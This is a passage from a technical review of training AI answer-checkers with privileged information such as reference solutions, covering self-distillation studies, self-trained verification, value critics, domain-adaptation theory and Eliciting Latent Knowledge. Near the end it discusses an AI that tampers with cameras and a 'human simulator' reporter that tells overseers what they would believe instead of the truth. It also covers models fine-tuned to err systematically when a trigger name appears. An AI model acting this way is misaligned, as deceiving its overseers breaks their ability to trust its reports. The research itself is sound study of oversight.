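q is a normalised geometric mean, because eᵃ is the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for "right" and eᵇ is the geometric mean of its probabilities for "wrong". In the example, a − b = 0.7 log 99 − 0.3 log 99 = 0.4 log 99, which is about 1.84. This makes q about 0.86, so the student assigns 86% confidence to attempts that are right 70% of the time.

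A more confident teacher makes this worse. If it gives 0.999 and 0.001, reverse KL takes the student to 0.94, while forward KL leaves it at 0.70. This overconfidence changes which attempts the student ranks highest only if the teacher's confidence varies. Suppose that in a second group eight of ten attempts are right, but the teacher gives only 0.9 and 0.1. Reverse KL then gives this better group 0.79, below the 0.86 of the first, so best-of-K selection between the two would pick the wrong one. Forward KL ranks them correctly, with 0.74 for the second group and 0.70 for the first.

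The example also shows that such a teacher adds little to the right-or-wrong labels. Training on the ten labels alone would give 0.70. A teacher that sees the key mostly repeats the label, so any further benefit to a checker would probably come from the written reasoning that leads to the verdict.

When the checker reasons, though, it is choosing actions again. A teacher that sees the solution can write "the error is in step 4" without examining the first three steps. A student that copies this learns to name a plausible step immediately, which is like opening one of the three doors at random, instead of working through every step, which is like opening the door with the code.

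### One model in both roles

In 2026 several groups applied privileged distillation to language models by using the same model as teacher and student. The two differ only in that the teacher's prompt contains the answer, a solution or some other help.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, wanted to learn from a stronger model whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. Their main method, *π-Distill*, trains both roles at once. Let s be the task and the history so far, o the model's output, I the privileged text and R the reward. The notation sg(·) means that the training step treats the enclosed quantity as fixed. The teacher's objective is

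J_teacher = E[R(o, s)] − β D(π_T(o | s, I) ‖ sg(π_S(o | s))),

with outputs drawn from the teacher. It rewards the teacher for succeeding and penalises it, with strength β, for outputs that the student would be unlikely to produce. This addresses the imitation gap from the teacher's side. The student's objective uses the same outputs:

J_student = E[(π_S(o | s)/sg(π_T(o | s, I))) R(o, s)] − β D(sg(π_T(o | s, I)) ‖ π_S(o | s)).

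The fraction corrects for the teacher having generated the outputs. The full objective is αJ_teacher + (1 − α)J_student. Even at α = 1, where only the teacher's term remains, the student can improve because the two share all their parameters.

Their second method, *on-policy self-distillation*, has the student write the outputs and compares it with the teacher on those:

J = E[R(o, s)] − β D(π_S(o | s) ‖ sg(π_T(o | s, I))).

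This is reverse KL, so it would give the overconfident 0.86 on the ten attempts if the output were only a verdict. A reward for correct verdicts would not fix the overconfidence. With +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, as in Hu and Chong's training, the checker earns the most reward by always answering yes to these attempts. At β = 1, the best q rises to 0.93.

Penaloza and colleagues tested both methods on tool-using tasks, such as planning trips and serving customers of an online shop. The privileged text came from the stronger model's successful attempts. It was either a full list of the model's actions, a list with the details removed, or a hint that the trained model wrote after reading the attempt. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, both methods beat the standard recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe had access to the hidden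 reasoning. The researchers also found that smaller models often cannot use privileged text at first and have to learn how, which is one reason to train the teacher too.

Most studies of on-policy self-distillation use a version without any reward. Robert and Qader go through it step by step. The student writes a solution to problem Q, typically cut off at 1,024 tokens (words or word pieces). The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives Q and the privileged text C and writes nothing. At each position it gives its probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. Training then reduces

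(1/N) Σᵢ D(π_T(· | Q, C, y₍<i₎) ‖ π_S(· | Q, y₍<i₎)),

where N is the length of the solution and y₍<i₎ is the part before position i. The student therefore gets a correction at every position, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one reward at the end. This version uses forward KL, with a cap on how much any single token can contribute.

### What the privileged text adds

The controlled studies of these methods train models to write solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, and score them by how often the final answer is right. None includes a checker, so the studies bear on checkers only indirectly, as evidence about what a model retains when it imitates a better-informed copy of itself.

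The most direct comparison is by Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained five models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and gave the teacher the full solution, only the final answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem. They then tested the students on four sets of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem. Average accuracy before training was 49.6%, and it changed by the following number of percentage points:

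| Teacher's extra text | Training on 256 tokens per solution | Training on 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Unrelated solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Giving the teacher the true solution rather than an irrelevant one added 1.6 points in the shorter setting and nothing in the longer one. Differences of a point or two are unreliable on so few problems, but the loss with the bare answer is larger and appears in both columns. That loss does not seem to come from what the answer contains. In a separate test on problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher had the correct answers, and to 42.2% when a fixed rule had made every answer wrong. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with the correct answers and to 58.9% with the wrong ones.

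Li and colleagues also found a confound that affects many reported gains. Qwen3 models can answer directly or "think" first, and a common set-up pairs a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly. Training this way raised the student's accuracy in thinking mode from 53.5% to 56.2%, averaged over three Qwen3 models. Accuracy still rose to 55.4% when the teacher saw no privileged text, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode.

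Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) built their study, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, around that control. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six versions of the privileged text, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace of nearly 5,000 tokens, all with the same final answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on part of this collection and tested it on 384 other problems. Training without any reference text gained 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the bare answer, 2.4 for the full trace, 3.1 for a polished solution and 1.7 for another problem's answer. The polished solution's lead of 1.3 points over no reference was the best evidence in this model that the text mattered, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

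The content of the reference still has some effect. Replacing the polished solution with one of equal length from another problem lowered the score by about 2 points. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace gave a score 2 points higher than no reference halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the starting model.

*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects when an 8-billion-parameter teacher trains a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On C-Eval, a broad set of exam questions in Chinese, the student scored 63.0 after training in which neither model had privileged text. Training with the final answer as privileged text gave a score of 59.5, below the untrained student's 60.4. Training with hints that listed the solution steps but did not carry them out gave 71.3. Adding the worked steps to the hints lowered the score to 63.1.

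This favours step hints, but the evidence is weaker than the scores make it look. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than either of the two, wrote the hints. Yu and colleagues also designed their training method around privileged text. The method compares teacher and student with the hint in view and trains the student to imitate the teacher strongly only where the teacher is still clearly better, so removing the text disables much of the method. Ordinary distillation without hints scored 65.2. When they gave the teacher hints in ordinary distillation, performance improved briefly and then deteriorated. So the gain came from the hints together with a way of filtering what the student copies.

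The bare answer was harmful in two of the three studies and harmless in the third. I would hesitate to apply either result to checkers. Li and colleagues measured how much each kind of text changes the teacher's predictions before training. With the bare answer, the teacher's first choice of token matched the student's at 98% of positions. Knowing that the answer is 12 changes few of the words in a solution, but it practically determines a checker's verdict.

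### Losses in models that reason at length

Self-distillation harms models that already reason at length the most. Li and colleagues found that when teacher and student both used thinking mode, accuracy across the three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 50.7% and responses grew 18% longer. The drop was much larger for a Qwen3-4B model at an earlier stage of training, when it had just learned to reason by imitation. Its accuracy fell from 34.7% to 2.0%, and it stopped putting its answers in the required format. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point left it at 33.7%.

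Zhang and colleagues isolated the student's own writing as a factor. They kept the problems, reference texts and tests fixed and changed only how the student wrote during training. Short direct answers produced gains, and long thinking responses produced losses in both model families. (The change also meant that training covered only the opening of each response, so length and mode are hard to separate.)

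One explanation is that a teacher that sees the answer gives low probability to words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe", which trains the student to reconsider less. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues measured relative losses of up to 17% in thinking models and traced them to this effect. The evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher also discouraged such words in short responses, where training helped. When they stopped penalising the student for these words there, it used them about as often as before and was no more accurate.

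If the explanation is even partly right, it matters more for checkers than for solvers. Looking for mistakes largely means doubting what is on the page, and a teacher with the reference solution has little need to doubt. Self-trained verification applies this kind of distillation to a checker, so it has to deal with that problem.

Changing the loss does not reliably help. Qwen3-4B dropped 4.4 points with forward KL and 30.3 with reverse KL, but the thinking-only version dropped 9.6 points with forward KL and only 1.2 with reverse KL. The ten-attempt example covers a single verdict, so it does not predict what happens over thousands of tokens.

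The method's main attraction is that it takes little compute. Li and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. For Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, self-distillation took 0.66 hours of GPU time and reached 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 hours and reached 37.1%. At 8 billion parameters, both methods lowered the score from 64.1%, self-distillation to 60.8% and GRPO to 63.4%.

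### Value critics that keep the answer

Some reinforcement-learning methods give privileged information to a *value critic*, a model that reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will earn. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the finished response earns 1, training reinforces the tokens written after the prediction with a strength of 0.4. If the response earns 0, training discourages them with a strength of 0.6. Developers discard the critic when training ends, so no model has to work without the privileged information later.

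Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, therefore gave the critic the reference answer, while the generator saw only the problem. The critic estimates

V(sₜ, a) ≈ E[R | sₜ, a],

where sₜ is the problem and the response so far, and a is the answer. Each problem has one fixed answer, so showing it does not change the correct prediction. It only makes that prediction easier to learn. In the simplest version of the method, where the update uses the final reward minus the critic's prediction, a poor critic makes training noisier but does not bias it towards wrong responses. The generator never imitates the critic, so there is no imitation gap.

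The benefit depended on the task. With about 40,000 mathematics problems, showing the critic the answer made it more accurate and improved the generator on unseen competition problems. Official solutions gave a smaller improvement, although only 7,300 of the problems had one. On a deliberately small set of 1,460 problems, performance on unseen problems rose faster but began to decline earlier, a sign of overfitting. Qi and colleagues also trained on open-ended prompts, where a language model graded each response against a list of criteria. Showing the critic those criteria improved its predictions but did not improve the generator.

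*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the same solution to a value critic and a self-teacher. The critic determines whether training reinforces a token, and the teacher can only strengthen or weaken a positive update by up to 20%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, this method beat the standard critic-based method by 2.6 points on one model and 1.8 on another. Self-distillation alone left both models worse than they were before training. The gain reflects the critic and the teacher together, so it does not show how much the privileged critic contributes alone.

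If a developer deployed such a critic as a checker, it would lack the answer it was trained to take as input. A critic trained without the answer avoids this problem, and at the end of a response it predicts whether the finished work is right, as Cobbe and colleagues trained their checker to do.

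## Training a checker to imitate itself with the solution in view

An answer key can teach a checker to recognise that a solution is wrong, but not to find the mistake. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses distillation to teach a checker to find mistakes. A model that misses the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it when also shown a correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. The paper therefore uses the model with the reference solution as the teacher, and trains the same model without that solution to produce the same verdict and critique.

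### Attempt, verdict, critique, revision

One problem in the paper gives a sequence whose first 2020 terms are the numbers 1 to 2020. Every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it, and the task is to find the limit, rounded down. The generator averaged the starting terms and answered 1010. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting terms are included in more of the averages and so have more weight. An untrained checker accepted the solution, but the trained checker rejected it and wrote that the limit is not simply the average of the starting terms.

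At deployment, the generator uses such a critique to revise its solution. Let x be the problem and y₀ the first attempt. In round r, the checker reads x and the latest attempt yᵣ₋₁ and writes a verdict vᵣ and a critique fᵣ. If the checker rejects the attempt, the generator reads x, yᵣ₋₁ and fᵣ and writes a new attempt yᵣ. The loop ends when the checker accepts an attempt or after the maximum number of rounds. The loop has no oracle, so a wrong solution that the checker accepts becomes the final answer.

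The training is on-policy self-distillation. The student writes a verdict and critique, z, on an attempt y, and the teacher also sees the reference solution y*. Training reduces

L_distil = E[JS(π_S(z | x, y), π_T(z | x, y, y*))].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. For the ten attempts in the previous section, it would give a confidence of 0.80, between the results for forward and reverse KL. To keep the verdicts accurate, Wu and Raghunathan add a reinforcement-learning term whose reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. The full loss is L_distil + λL_verdict, where λ sets the weight of the verdict term.

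### Results on hard mathematics

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and checker. From the mathematics dataset DAPO, they kept only problems that were difficult for the model. It had solved the "Hard" problems at least once in 32 attempts but less than a fifth of the time, and had never solved the "Hardest" ones. They trained on both sets together and removed test problems that closely resembled a training problem, which left about 150 test problems in each set. They ran 32 separate loops of up to 20 rounds on every test problem.

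On Hard problems, 27.4% of loops ended with a right answer when the checker was trained, compared with 20.6% when it was not, a relative improvement of about a third. On the Hardest problems, the figure with the trained checker was 5.5%, about twice the untrained figure and a gain of about three percentage points. Wu and Raghunathan's statement that the method "roughly doubles" accuracy on hard mathematics is therefore true only of the Hardest set. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 17.8% on Hard problems and 2.7% on the Hardest without a checker, but it had no chance to revise its answers.

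Other ways of training the checker achieved much less. Rewarding it for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. Adding a reward for critiques that GPT-5.2 rated highly, as a stand-in for DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier, had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques gave no gain. Wu and Raghunathan argue that fine-tuning teaches the student to continue the teacher's text, and that the student does poorly once its own text starts to differ.

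Self-trained verification also improved smaller checkers. The same generator reached 26.4% on Hard problems with a trained 4-billion-parameter checker and 21.7% with a trained 1.7-billion-parameter one, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter checker.

### Better verdicts or better critiques?

A trained checker can help by catching more wrong solutions or by explaining mistakes better. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the checker's verdicts with true ones and varied only the text the generator received after a rejection. In the baseline, this text was a fixed sentence stating that the solution appeared to be incorrect. On Hard problems, an untrained checker's critiques added 5.2 points to the baseline, and the trained checker's critiques added another 3.2.

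So the training improved the critiques, but this explains only part of the 6.8-point difference between the full systems. Much of the rest probably came from better verdicts, though the two effects need not add up exactly. When the two checkers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained checker's acceptances were right three to five times as often. This is also some evidence against the worry that a teacher with the solution in view makes its student less skeptical, since a more credulous checker would have accepted more wrong solutions.

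The critiques themselves are still poor, even in the examples that Wu and Raghunathan chose to publish. One problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The trained checker rightly rejected an answer of 54, but wrote that the solution had overlooked cases where one factor is divisible by 4. Those cases do not belong in the count, because they make the whole product divisible by 4. In a problem about a slow watch, the critique gives 140 hours first as the student's mistake and then as the correct figure. A critique of another attempt at the triples problem opens by calling the final answer of 14 incorrect. This may be an effect of the imitation gap, since only the teacher, with the solution in view, could tell that immediately.

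### Training the generator in the loop

Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator inside the loop while keeping the checker fixed. The reward came from the answer key, so the generator gained nothing by merely persuading the checker. They started from a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving. Its accuracy, averaged over the two problem sets, changed as follows:

| Generator's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
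|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, checking its own work | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained checker | 31.2% | 43.3% |

First attempts improved by 7.5 points, even though no checker had yet seen them. Most of that gain did not require privileged information. A generator that wrote its own critiques without a reference solution gained 6.1 of those points, and 9.0 of the 12.9 points gained after 20 rounds.

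### How much the teacher finds

The method assumes that the teacher can find errors once it has the solution. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They gave several models a problem, its reference solution and a wrong attempt, and asked them to list the errors, with a quotation for each. They compared the lists with errors that one strong model had marked and two others had confirmed. Qwen3-8B, the model that Wu and Raghunathan used, quoted something within five sentences of a marked error in only 22% to 27% of wrong attempts, depending on the task. GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%.

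Some of Qwen3-8B's misses were failures to quote exactly or follow the format. The attempts also came from a smaller model working on logic puzzles and different mathematics problems, so the rate in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments may have been higher. But a teacher that overlooks many errors would help explain critiques like the one about the watch.

Maniparambil and colleagues also tested a teacher that assigns probabilities to the words of an attempt without writing anything itself. Adding the reference solution to its prompt changed those probabilities barely more at the errors than elsewhere. The average change over an attempt did not reliably distinguish right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. When they put a critique in the prompt instead, the probabilities shifted at the errors, strongly with GPT-5.2's critiques and weakly with the model's own. They conclude that finding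 an error requires searching for it, and that a model has to write in order to search.

In self-trained verification, too, the teacher only assigns probabilities, here to the words of the student's critique. If the student writes "the error is in step", the teacher has to favour the right number without first writing out its own comparison. A teacher that wrote a critique with the solution in view before scoring the student's might do better. Some evidence for this comes from models that solve problems. Robert and Qader report that when Kara and Ersoy trained solvers, a teacher that saw a critique of the student's steps led to accuracy 5.3 points higher than one that saw the reference solution.

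### Fine-tuning that did work

Supervised fine-tuning failed for Wu and Raghunathan, but it had already worked in SCRIT, a method that Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as both teacher and student. Seven other models wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the teacher critiqued each one using a different, correct solution to the same problem as a reference. It noted the reference's main ideas, checked the attempt step by step, stopped at the first error and wrote a corrected solution.

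The same model, now without the reference, then judged the correction, and Tang and colleagues kept the critique only if the model found no fault. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed. The filter was meant to remove critiques in which the teacher approved every step and then rejected the final answer, a shortcut available to a grader that has the answer. They fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of the remaining critiques, with the references removed. A model had written the answer key, and people who checked a sample of 100 answers found about 85% of them correct.

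Tang and colleagues scored the trained critic by whether its corrected solution reached the right answer. The average over three kinds of test rose from 53.0% to 58.3%. When the model wrote its training critiques of the same solutions without references, the average reached 55.1%, so the references account for about three of the five points gained. The references helped more with locating errors, where the score, which combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose from 37.8 to 45.1 with them and only to 38.7 without.

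The larger model and the filter may each explain why fine-tuning worked here. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a similar success with a small grader. The grader wrote assessments with an expert grader's feedback in view, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned the feedback. Fine-tuning on the rest closed about 80% of the performance gap. Both projects removed critiques that relied too openly on the hidden material, and this filtering may matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and distillation.

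Developers can also train a critic on the effects of its critiques. In *RefCritic* (2025), the generator writes eight revisions for each critique, and the critic learns from whether they succeed. The critic does not have to imitate a better-informed teacher at this stage, but every critique requires eight more solutions. Wu and Raghunathan list training of this kind as future work.

### A recipe that transfers and a checker that transfers

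Every test of self-trained verification so far described is a withheld-oracle test, because the checker trained on mathematics and then judged mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan's largest gains, however, are in science. They used SciKnowEval, a set of questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, and selected Hard and Hardest questions as before:

| Generator and checker | Hardest | Hard |
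|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checker | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained checker | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained checker | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no checker | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no checker | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The paper describes the science experiment as the same recipe applied to SciKnowEval, which most naturally means that a new checker was trained on science questions with science solutions. The paper never quite states this, and its appendix has only mathematics examples. On that reading, the science result is another withheld-oracle test. It is good evidence that a developer with reference solutions in a new field can repeat the training there, but no evidence that a checker trained on mathematics can judge science. Design memos have no reference solutions, so only a checker that transfers from another field would help with them.

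Part of the science gain may also be specific to the dataset. Qwen3-235B did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B despite being about seven times larger, so some of the difficulty may lie in what SciKnowEval counts as a right answer. A checker could learn that from training on the same dataset.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a checker transfers. Each training example has two responses to a request and a person's short reason for preferring one. Only the teacher, not the student, sees the reason. On two benchmarks from outside the training data, the distilled 30-billion-parameter judge averaged 80.2%, and the same model trained only on verdicts averaged 80.3%. The distilled judge did better on factual accuracy in one of the benchmarks (79% to 72%) and worse on mathematics (81% to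 87%).

The average rose to 82.5% when they trained on only 30% of the tokens and left out the tokens where the reason had most narrowed the teacher's choice of words. They compared different percentages on the same two benchmarks, so some of that gain may be luck. The benchmarks also test new datasets more than new domains, since the training examples already covered code, science and general requests.

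Tang and colleagues ran a genuine held-out-domain test. They compared their mathematics-trained critic with a second critic that they had trained on 10,000 science critiques, using sets that mixed right and wrong solutions:

| Critic's training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics critiques | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Science critiques | 61.8% | 67.4% |

Some skill in critique carries over to a domain left out of training. Training on mathematics raised performance on science by 8.6 points, compared with 14.6 for training on science. Training on science raised performance on mathematics by 1.6 points, compared with 4.3 for training on mathematics, though the science training used far fewer examples.

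The science average combines very different results, though. Nearly nine tenths of the mathematics-trained critic's gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of exam questions that includes mathematics, where its score rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the critic corrected more of the deliberately wrong solutions (25.3%, up from 16.3%), but its score on the mixed set fell from 31.1% to 29.5%, so it may also have become more likely to reject right solutions. The scores also reflect solving as well as checking, because the critic has to reach the right answer itself. Science exam questions are also close to mathematics problems because both have definite answers.

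## Which rule a checker learns from an oracle

Which rule a checker learns from the oracle's verdicts matters because two checkers can agree on every coding record and still disagree about a design memo.

At least four rules could roughly fit the labels that Hu and Chong took from unit tests. Under *correctness*, the checker accepts work that is right. Under *oracle prediction*, it accepts work that would pass these particular tests. Under *resemblance*, it accepts work that looks like earlier work that passed. Under *own answer*, it accepts work that matches what the checker itself would have produced. The table shows two cases from training and four from deployment:

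| Case | Correctness | Oracle prediction | Resemblance | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a routine fix that works | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Training: a broken patch from an agent that got stuck | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Deployment: a tidy patch that fails on an input the tests never try | reject | accept | accept | accept, if the checker would make the same mistake |
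| Deployment: a working patch that uses an unusual method | accept | accept, unless the tests are too strict | reject | reject |
| Deployment: a polished memo with a flaw the checker would also miss | reject | no tests exist | accept | accept |
| Deployment: a rough memo with a good idea the checker would not have had | accept | no tests exist | reject | reject |

The own-answer rule is particularly risky when the same language model is both generator and checker, as in most of Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, because the checker then accepts the mistakes that both make.

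A real checker probably mixes these rules, but where the oracle is wrong, training rewards predicting the oracle and penalises correct judgements. Suppose two thirds of the records in a training set passed their tests, one in five of those passes was undeserved (about the share on SWE-bench Verified), and every failure was deserved. A checker that judged correctness perfectly would match 87% of the labels, while one that predicted the test results perfectly would match them all. More training on those labels would move the checker away from judging correctness.

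### What theory guarantees in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the standard bound on how much worse a learned rule can do after a move. Let S be the source domain, where the labels come from, and T the target domain. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a rule h in each. Then every rule h that training could produce satisfies

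ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how much the rate at which two rules disagree can differ between the source and target domains. If a pair of rules disagrees on 10% of source cases and 25% of target cases, the difference is 0.15. The largest such difference over all pairs of available rules is ½d. The last term, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), is the total error over both domains of the best joint rule h*, the available rule for which that total is lowest.

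An example with invented figures for the memos shows each step of the proof. Suppose a checker is wrong on 22% of code records, and the best joint rule is wrong on 4% of code records and 6% of memos. Whenever the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 26% of code records. If ½d is 0.15, their disagreement rate can be at most 15 points higher on memos, which makes it at most 41%. Adding the joint rule's 6% error on memos, the checker is wrong on at most 47% of them. The formula gives the same total, 22 + 15 + (4 + 6) = 47.

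A developer can measure the source error with the oracle and estimate the divergence without any labels for memos, because the divergence depends only on disagreements between rules. Ben-David and colleagues proved that estimates from unlabelled samples converge to the true value if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. They also showed that a developer can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, with higher accuracy indicating that the domains are further apart.

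This estimate would be discouraging for a checker based on a language model, because such a model can easily tell a memo from a coding record. It is also flexible enough to represent two checkers that agree on all code records and disagree on all memos. A single pair like that raises ½d to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Restricting training to simpler rules would lower the divergence, but it would probably raise λ, since a simple rule is less likely to work for both code and memos. With a bound of 100%, the theory cannot rule out that the checker will fail, though the checker may still work.

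λ does require labels from the target domain, because it includes an error rate on memos. A developer who had enough reliable labels to estimate it could use them to score the checker directly and would not need the bound. λ also absorbs the oracle's mistakes. In the earlier example, a perfect judge of correctness disagrees with 13% of the training labels, which would count towards λ even if it judged every memo correctly.

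*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner without target labels needs both a small divergence and a good joint rule to have a guarantee. This holds even if the standard of correctness is the same in both domains, so that any given case would receive the same label in either.

In their simplest example, cases lie along a line. The source cases are at odd positions, starting from 1, and the oracle rejects them all. The target cases are at even positions, starting from 0, and all deserve to be accepted. Each available rule accepts everything below some cut-off and rejects everything above it. No case occurs in both domains, so the labels never conflict, and on a fine enough grid the divergence between the domains is tiny. Yet any rule that fits the source cases rejects nearly all the target cases. Unlabelled target cases would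 not reveal the problem, because they would look the same if they deserved rejection.

*VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) offers a bound for process reward models trained on proof tools' step labels, to explain why such checkers also improve on informal reasoning. The bound adds to the training error a penalty of at least the *total variation distance* between training steps and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of steps. If every training step is in a proof tool's formal language and every test step is in ordinary English, the set of steps in the formal language has probability 1 in training and 0 in the test. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, so it can't explain the transfer in the case where it is most surprising.

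Another drawback of total variation is that it cannot be reliably estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, as the 2009 paper had already pointed out. VeriBound also has no term for a change in the standard of correctness between formal and informal work. Its experiments give it little support, since one row of results lists an error of 0.082 beside an accuracy of 78.6%, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

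Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, avoid assumptions about the two domains by keeping the oracle available during learning. Their checker receives an arbitrary sequence of solutions, predicts where the first mistake is in each, and then learns the true location. They derive the best possible trade-off between accepting faulty steps and rejecting good ones. Their guarantees assume that some rule in the checker's class always agrees with the oracle. These results are useful where an expert can keep correcting the checker, or where a full set of correct solutions can replace the expert, but neither is available for the memo.

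### Reporting the truth or predicting the human

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the same difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, with people as the oracle. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the cameras show an old picture. To predict the video correctly then, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

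People can label only the situations they understand, so the reporter trains on those. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly and so have identical training loss. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of the diamond into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. When the tampering is too subtle for anyone to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. The human simulator predicts its oracle, which here is a person instead of a set of tests, and labelling mistakes give it an advantage in training in the same way.

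Christiano and colleagues argue that once the predictor is large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator, so training that favours simple solutions will favour the simulator. The simulator needs an entire model of how a person reasons, but the size of that model is fixed. The translator looks simpler at first because it only has to look up a few concepts, but this gets harder as the predictor grows. Finding the diamond is easy if the predictor represents the room as rigid objects, and takes many more steps if it represents the room as atoms or fields.

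They considered several remedies and looked for a way each could fail:

| Remedy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person who planned the tampering labels the case | The planner knows things an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a more careful human observer |
| AI assistants improve people's understanding before they label | People can label harder cases | The predictor still learns some things that people and assistants cannot learn at a similar cost |
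| Penalise the reporter's computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training questions may be easy enough that simulating a person is cheap |
| Penalise reliance on late stages of the predictor | The theft comes before the final video | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice the theft |

They found the penalty on computation more promising than most proposals, since a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to that too, in which a reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

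These arguments show that training can fail, but not how likely failure is. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal with one plausible failure, however unlikely. They thought it plausible that ordinary training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. Today's checkers also start from language models trained on vast amounts of human writing. That probably makes human concepts easier to find inside them, which helps the translator, but it also makes people's judgments easier to predict. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

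### Experiments that pull the rules apart

The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date. Their designs are still useful because each includes cases where the competing rules give different answers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for instance, the models learned to accept a sum in the "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

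They then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the right answers in Alice's prompts. A probe could do this by detecting either what is true or what the model is about to say, since the two coincide for Alice. In Bob's prompts the two differ, and there the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method scored 89% on a scale where 0% is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 100% is that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. It still scored 75% when the probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUC in that test was 0.79, compared with 0.53 at the 0% end of the scale and 0.87 at the 100% end.

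Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one on the training prompts, which requires no labels from Bob's prompts. Choosing an early layer is similar to penalising reliance on late stages of the predictor.

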